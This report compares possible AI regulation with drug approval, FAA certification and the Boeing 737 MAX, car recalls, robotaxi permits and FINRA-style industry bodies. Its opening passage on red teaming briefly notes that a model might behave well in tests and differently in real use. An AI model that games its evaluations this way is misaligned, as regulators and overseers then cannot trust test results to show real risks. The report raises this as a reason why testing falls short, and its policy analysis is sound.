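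Clinical trials are the hardest part of drug approval to replace for AI models. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients, and doctors already know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. AI developers mostly rely on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams similarly tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. A model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently in real use. A later Ada Lovelace Institute study found that evaluations alone can't establish that a model is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

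Tests work better for some dangers than for others. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may just not have prompted it well. An AI regulator could also approve a company's test protocols, an FDA practice described in *Safe before sale*. If a developer has to set its tests and passing scores in advance, it can't simply report the results it likes best.

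Drug approval is also hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no defined use. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease, but a single model may tutor a child, write software and answer questions about viruses. AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* argues that FDA-style approval fits specific applications much better than the underlying models. The FDA already regulates medical applications this way, and had authorized more than 800 devices that use AI by 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. But approving applications would do little to stop someone from misusing the underlying model directly.

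A regulator could instead ignore whether a model is useful and consider only whether it gives people too much help with a few catastrophic acts. It could also approve a model for some users and not others, as governments do with prescription drugs. Anthropic's limits on who can use Mythos already resemble a prescription system, but without doctors and pharmacists. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulation relies heavily on these professionals to control how people use a product after approval.

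A drug also stays the same after approval, so reports from thousands of patients all concern the same molecule. Developers and their customers change models all the time, which makes it harder to apply lessons from one version to another. Requiring a new approval for every change would be slow and would discourage safety fixes. The FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI partly address this problem. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, including how it will test them, and make those changes later without a new application. A regulator could similarly let frontier developers strengthen filters at any time but require a new review before they give a model riskier tools.

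Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it didn't begin reviewing most drugs before sale until the 1930s. They suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could gradually provide the knowledge needed for approval. They admit that this approach is risky if the first major incident is a catastrophe.

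Some opponents of an AI approval agency think the current American system is even worse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that such an agency would be open to regulatory capture and political abuse, but still wants Congress to replace the current system with one set out in law.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

A regulator can also approve a product gradually. In 2026 Utah was running a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renewed common prescriptions, sending appropriate renewals straight to the pharmacy. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could handle that class alone. Reviewers then checked a random sample of about 10%.

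Two state bodies had to agree to the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot relax a rule for a company by itself, because the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreements are temporary, and the office describes the program as a 12-month test, not an endorsement of the technology. Even so, 11 of 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April. The two state bodies replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

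The first stage mainly finds common mistakes. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The later sampling can also miss rare errors. If the AI made 10 serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all of them. The state could reduce this risk by also tracking what happens to patients.

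Gradual approval suits prescription renewals because each mistake mostly affects one patient and a doctor can recognize it. A frontier developer could handle a model's ordinary faults similarly, giving more users access as evidence accumulates. This approach would provide much less assurance about a model that might help with a biological attack, because thousands of harmless conversations are weak evidence of what one skilled attacker could do.

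## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is another common model for regulating AI. On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted the United States to regulate models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government would ensure that unsafe releases were "blocked or reversed."

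### Amodei's proposal

The essay, which Anthropic released alongside a draft bill, lists five elements:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter a release if the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
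- The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and regularly test their own defenses.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He still sees that risk. He writes that a developer working from a fixed list of safety requirements may put 95% of its effort into ones that matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary policies.

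Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Whether the tests would favor large companies depends largely on which models they cover, as with the review of GPT-5.6. The essay doesn't give the computing threshold or explain who could change it.

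Amodei also writes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. The FAA's history is relevant because the agency delegates some of its certification work to the companies it regulates.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for its manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that the individual plane is safe to fly.

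To get a type certificate, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then does this work, which might involve calculations, laboratory tests or test flights, and someone has to make a "finding" that the results satisfy each rule. The FAA issues the certificate once the design has met all the rules. For a new version of an existing plane, the manufacturer can seek an amended certificate, and the parts it hasn't changed can often stay under older rules.

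For decades, the FAA has let some manufacturers' employees make some certification findings on its behalf. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA expanded manufacturers' authority in 2005 through a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Under this program, Boeing runs and pays a unit of its own employees, called authorized representatives, who act for the FAA.

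This arrangement makes sense partly because the engineers who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA already struggles to find enough engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), and it would need many more to make every finding itself. Delegation also saves time because manufacturers don't have to wait for an official to make each routine decision. The FAA (2025) says that letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates frees government inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

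The drawback is that authorized representatives must serve both the FAA and the company that employs them. The FAA knew this was a problem before it certified the 737 MAX, because its investigations had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company instead. In a 2015 settlement covering these and other problems, Boeing paid $12 million, about five hours of its 2018 gross profit, and agreed that the two people in charge of its unit would not advocate for the company.

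### A system that pilots had not heard of

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It was the 12th new version of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose rose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

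The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it. Pilots could stop this by flipping two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but they first had to work out what was happening.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their 737 pilots in simulators. In 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had firm orders for 200 planes and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with that airline alone.

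### What the FAA was not told

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to share it.

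In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in their meeting notes that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also didn't redo its failure analysis for the more powerful version.

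Some authorized representatives did notice the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, and another raised similar concerns after a test flight in June 2016. They told their colleagues at Boeing, who did not make adequate changes, but they didn't tell the FAA.

Pressure from the company may help explain this. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities also criticized this pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

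Besides problems with delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency.

A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general broadly supports the committee's account. The inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, but also that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Enforcing the existing rules better would therefore not have been enough, because they let Boeing withhold important information.

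### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the switches. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but didn't mention the switches. The next day MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

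Both Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings that didn't mention MCAS by name. The FAA had named it in a draft but then deleted the reference. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The estimate helps explain why officials thought they could wait. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two years on average, or about a 19% chance of a crash in any five months. The risk that winter should have been lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. But a regulator also has to consider how severe the harm could be and whether a milder measure would protect the public, as the US health secretary did with phenformin. Here the milder measure was a warning that didn't name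 the faulty system, which was a poor substitute for grounding the planes.

On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for about 20 months.

### Why a second regulator helped

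China, the European Union, Canada and others barred the MAX from their airspace before the FAA grounded it, and they didn't need American permission to do so. The FAA had certified the plane, so grounding it meant admitting that the agency might have made a mistake. Foreign authorities had less reason to hesitate. If the FAA alone had been able to ground the MAX, passengers elsewhere would have had to wait for it to act.

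But other regulators didn't prevent either crash. They had largely relied on the FAA's original certification, and none grounded the plane in the more than four months between the crashes. When several governments rely on one government's tests, they can all repeat its mistake, and the same could happen with AI. Britain's AI Security Institute can catch more of CAISI's errors if it tests models itself than if it only reads CAISI's results.

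### The reform law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each new employee a company selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the law allows larger penalties for undue pressure on those employees. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two earlier cases that involved such pressure.

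Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing influenced the FAA's simulator tests even while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same issue a Boeing pilot had identified in 2012.

The FAA now examines new designs more closely. It certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade. The agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and how pilots would respond (FAA, 2026). Part of the delay came from a redesign of the engine anti-ice system, which the FAA required because the engine inlet could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. In October the FAA certified the larger MAX 10. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

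Boeing still had manufacturing problems. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. The FAA capped production at 38 MAX jets a month and later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations, including one involving the door plug, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*.

The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, so the agency itself had approved the Alaska plane for delivery. This change did not prevent the accident. Investigators found that the panel's bolts were missing, which is hard to see in a finished plane. This supports the FAA's argument that its inspectors should spend more time watching assembly. But a later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw production of the 737 and 787, according to the Office of Senator Tammy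 Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

The FAA also took over certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some planes of both types on alternating weeks. After eight months of comparing the results, the FAA (2026) said that it and Boeing had reached similar findings, and it returned full authority to Boeing from July 20, 2026. By then it had also raised the production cap to 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

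Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks was a sensible test because they judged similar planes. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing its work with the agency's own. The trial also covered only the final check on each plane, so it is weak evidence of whether Boeing's engineers would report a dangerous flaw in a new design.

### The long safety record

There is also strong evidence that delegation is compatible with safe aviation. Flying became much safer over the decades in which manufacturers' employees made findings for the FAA, and the inspector general noted in the summary of the MAX audit that the agency had "historically maintained an excellent safety record."

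Aviation's safety record is weaker evidence that delegation makes flying safe. Airlines also benefited from accident investigations, better pilot training and more reliable engines. Much of the record dates from before 2005, when the FAA gave manufacturers more control over their authorized employees.

Government review can fail too. In 2013 regulators grounded the 787 worldwide after two battery failures. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's reviewers had missed the omission. If the FAA ended delegation, it would have to make thousands of routine findings itself, leaving less time for unfamiliar systems like that battery or MCAS. It seems better for the FAA to delegate routine work and examine what is new and dangerous itself than to delegate everything or nothing, and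 this is roughly how it handled the MAX 7.

### What applies to AI developers

Frontier AI developers already do most of their own safety testing. In one respect they have more freedom than Boeing did, because no American law makes their testers representatives of the government.

The clearest lesson is that developers should have to report alarming test results even if they think the results break no rule. For example, if a model gives a tester serious help with a biological weapon in one experiment, the regulator should see that result and the developer's explanation. The regulator should also decide what counts as a new model. Otherwise a developer could describe a much more capable system as an update, as Boeing did with MCAS, and avoid a new review.

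Testers also need protection from their employers. An AI company that has promised customers a model by a certain date has a reason to discourage testers from reporting problems, much as Boeing had with Southwest. Testers could have the right to report directly to the regulator, and the regulator could survey them anonymously itself. Boeing had its own survey results in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, but the House committee later had to get them from a whistleblower. Amodei's outside testers would be more independent than employees, though they could still face pressure if developers chose and paid them.

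Delegation would be riskier for AI because the standards are less developed. An aviation engineer can often check a part against a detailed rule, such as how much force a wing must withstand. There is no agreed test for whether a model gives too much help to someone planning an attack, so a developer's employee would have much more room for judgment. The government would need enough experts of its own to question that judgment. It could start with an arrangement similar to the FAA's alternating weeks. CAISI and the developer would test the same models separately and compare results before the government relied on the developer's tests alone.

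## Vehicle recalls and driverless car permits

A carmaker in the United States certifies for itself that a new model meets federal safety standards, and can sell it without the government certificate that an aircraft manufacturer needs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, investigates possible defects once the vehicles are on the road, and can order a recall. California requires a company to get a state permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads. Both governments have dealt with AI software that failed in traffic, so they have more experience of recalling AI products than most regulators.

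### Certifying your own car

The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that the traffic fatality rate has fallen by 80% over the past six decades, and attributes part of the decline to federal standards for equipment such as seat belts and airbags. Self-certification suits these standards because NHTSA can buy a car and test it. But no federal standard specifies how well software must drive, so a company with an AI driver certifies little beyond the vehicle itself.

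Some existing standards also assume a human driver. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. These driverless cars have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them under all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit on the day service began, partly to find out how many standards Tesla had decided did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit does not by itself take the cars off the road.

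### How a recall works

A recall often begins with complaints from drivers. NHTSA received 701 complaints about Honda and Acura vehicles whose engines allegedly failed to restart after shutting off at a stop to save fuel. The agency usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious, it moves to an engineering analysis, as it did with these vehicles in November 2026. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and the company still won't issue a recall, a panel considers whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. Most companies file a recall before that point. Unlike NHTSA, the FDA can't order recalls of most drugs.

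The company then tells NHTSA what is wrong and how it plans to fix it. It must mail a notice to owners within 60 days and offer the fix for free. If the fix isn't ready by then, the company sends an interim notice and a second one later. Owners can usually keep driving in the meantime, so a car recall normally means fixing the cars rather than withdrawing them.

The company reports how many vehicles it has fixed, quarterly for two years and then annually for three more. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives an average completion rate of 62.1% for cars and light trucks that the major manufacturers recalled between 2018 and 2022. NHTSA measured this at the fifth quarterly report and excluded some vehicles, such as those that owners had scrapped or exported. The agency can't verify the companies' counts.

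### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role.

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings that began in October 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model it had equipped with Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the fix:

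- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the control stalk, and turns it off completely if the driver accidentally overrides the steering
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and signs on ordinary roads
- closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
- larger and more prominent warnings on the screens of two models

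Tesla sent the fix to its cars as a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a dealer. By the end of March 2024, about 90% of the cars had it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). At the fifth quarterly report, the completion rate was 98.4%, compared with an average of 62.1% for recalls in general. By the end of 2025, only 23,728 cars still lacked the update.

### Did the fix work?

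On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved a loss of traction, and in the other five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

The single-pull setting was supposed to prevent that last kind of crash. But on cars already on the road it was off by default, and drivers could turn it on or off in a menu, even while driving. A car whose owner never touched the menu still counted as fixed. NHTSA's test center also covered the driver-monitoring camera and found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks, so the agency had to evaluate a fix that could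 change.

The 20 crashes don't prove that the fix failed, because that many could have happened even if it had halved the crash rate. To find out whether the rate had fallen, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update.

Outsiders have even less information. Companies must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on at any time within 30 seconds of the impact, but Tesla redacts important parts of the public versions of its reports. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Missouri that local news covered as an ordinary accident. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was on, but redacted the account of what happened from the public version.

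As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. The delay doesn't imply that the agency found a problem. Another inquiry, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, took more than four years, and the agency closed it in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

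A software recall is therefore quick to deliver but hard to verify, and the same is probably true of a fix to a hosted AI model. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, reached every user at once, but its success against the technique Amazon reported is weak evidence that it works against similar ones. A regulator would have to test variations on the original failure and would need to know whenever the developer changed the fix.

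### California's permits and the end of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. Companies that charge for rides also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it decides the cars pose an unreasonable risk. Autopilot needs no such permit because a human is still responsible for driving.

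In August 2023, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

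Cruise met with the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed footage that ended at the first stop, and it didn't mention the dragging. Officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

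Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings with regulators, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The employees had relied on the video to show the dragging and didn't point it out, so even on this more favorable account, Cruise failed to tell its regulator the most important fact about the accident.

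Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM stopped funding its robotaxis and moved the remaining work into driver assistance. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause, but it had set Cruise back more than a year.

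### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has issued several software recalls. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA. In June it recalled 3,871 because the software might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo had begun reviewing such incidents in April. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a solution. It began updating the software on June 16.

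On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company from California's freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries.

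The DMV announced the restriction six days after it took effect. Waymo also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country, its second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 20, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One of the two problems still had no fix at the end of the month.

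NHTSA was also questioning an older Waymo fix, a software update meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Waymo had reported that the update reached every affected vehicle by November 17, 2025, three weeks before the company filed the recall. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and it opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026. Waymo's growth might explain part of this, since more cars encounter more school buses, but a fix that worked well should have made the incidents rare.

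### Safer on average, with new kinds of failure

Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles through June with the record of comparable human drivers and found 82% fewer injury crashes, Fortune reported in November 2026. If that is right, banning Waymo entirely would lead to about 100 injury crashes for every 18 it has now, assuming its passengers switched to cars with human drivers.

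Waymo calculated this figure itself, and it depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles probably come from city streets. It is also too early to say much about deaths. Crashes in the United States kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

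Average safety figures can also hide risks to particular people. Waymo's passengers and most other people on the street may be safer, while a road worker behind cones faces a danger that careful human drivers seldom pose. Because the cars run similar software, many can make the same mistake on the same night, as three did on Route 101.

A regulator in this position should usually restrict the product only where it fails. The DMV did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. Its suspension of Cruise was much broader, but that was reasonable because the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise told it about the cars. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the freeway bar will lead to some crashes that those cars would have avoided. The DMV could estimate how many if Waymo gave it separate crash figures for freeways. It could also test the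 next fix in staged construction zones before lifting the bar.

A regulator could similarly block one dangerous use of a frontier model and leave its other uses available. However, a good average record is weak evidence about the risk of a single catastrophe.

### Two authorities on the same road

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles, while states decide who may drive on their roads. Driverless software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so both have a claim to regulate it. (Whether federal law should override state laws on AI more generally is a separate dispute in Congress.)

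This overlap has let each government act when the other hadn't or couldn't. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise in mid-October 2023, but the cars kept running until California suspended the permits about a week later. Waymo's June recall let its cars return to freeways once they had the new software, and California stepped in when the problem came back. California has no say over Cybercabs in Austin, and its driverless permits don't cover Autopilot, but NHTSA could investigate both. Having two authorities also made it harder for Cruise to leave something out, since the DMV first heard about the dragging from another agency.

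This arrangement burdens the companies, which have to report to several agencies and satisfy each one separately. Persuading the DMV to lift its bar, for example, wouldn't end NHTSA's inquiry into school buses. One state's decision can also affect the whole country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in five areas. Only two, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, are in California, but passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin also lost the service. Waymo chose to stop in those three cities, but a company that kept using software California had called an imminent hazard would be in a very bad position after a fatal crash in Texas.

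An AI developer would have even more reason than a robotaxi company to apply one state's order everywhere, because the developer of a hosted model often can't tell where its users are. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners.

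## Industry bodies that enforce rules in finance and nuclear power

Boeing and American carmakers check much of their own work. Companies in some other industries have set up a joint body that inspects all of them and puts pressure on those that fall short. A body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency, is called a self-regulatory organization. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has much less legal power than FINRA and keeps its findings secret. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI, and Bloomberg soon reported that the Trump administration was considering one.

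### How FINRA polices brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, has relied on self-regulatory organizations since 1934. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, explains that every American brokerage firm and broker must register with one of these organizations, FINRA, to trade securities. This covers more than 3,000 firms, which employed 639,723 registered brokers in 2025, according to FINRA (2026). The firms' fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion.

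FINRA writes detailed rules on how firms treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. Minor changes take effect when FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A major rewrite needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm can no longer do business as a broker. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, as Thomas notes in a second essay, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

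### FINRA's record and its critics

FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, $75.6 million in fines and surrendered profits, and $24 million in repayments to customers. FINRA expelled four firms that year, roughly one in 800.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before. Total sanctions rose 77% to $154 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). But InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that the total included a $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities, without which fines would have fallen by 15%. One of the lawyers behind the count suggested that a strong stock market had led to fewer cases and that FINRA was settling more problems informally. The totals can't show whether brokers are behaving better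 or FINRA is going easier on them.

FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market, seriously failed to police its own members. In 1994 economists found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more outsiders on the predecessor's board. FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member, but the SEC missed his fraud too, despite detailed tips.

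Small firms complain that FINRA goes after them more than it does their larger competitors. FINRA denied a claim that its formal actions against small firms had risen 90% between 2020 and 2025, but acknowledged a "far more modest increase," according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. Other critics object that FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which could give it a reason to punish. This seems a minor problem, since the 2024 fines came to only about 6% of its budget. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites a broader objection the newspaper had published a year earlier, that such bodies are an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state."

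### Nuclear operators as hostages

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO sends teams that include experts from other utilities to inspect each plant against performance standards that the industry helped write. It gives each plant a confidential rating, and utility heads learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies mainly on embarrassment and pressure from other executives.

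In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that operators accepted INPO's scrutiny because a second serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, gives a similar explanation in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which lists 27 INPO members.

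The operators also share financial losses. Private insurers cover each plant for only $500 million, according to Thomas. If an accident costs more, the federal Price-Anderson Act makes the operators of all the other reactors help pay, up to a limit. A plant's INPO rating can also affect its insurance premiums. In 2012 a poster on the nuclear industry forum NukeWorker wrote that a good rating "keeps the insurance rate lower, the regulators off your back."

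Peer pressure sometimes worked only with government backing. Rees describes how INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made no major changes until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. The NRC had learned that operators were sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter, and the owner's two top executives soon left.

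*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade group, NEI, says that safety and reliability improved consistently over two decades, and credits INPO, the NRC and the utilities themselves. Since INPO and the NRC have both monitored every American plant, nobody can say how well INPO would have done alone.

### The price of confidentiality

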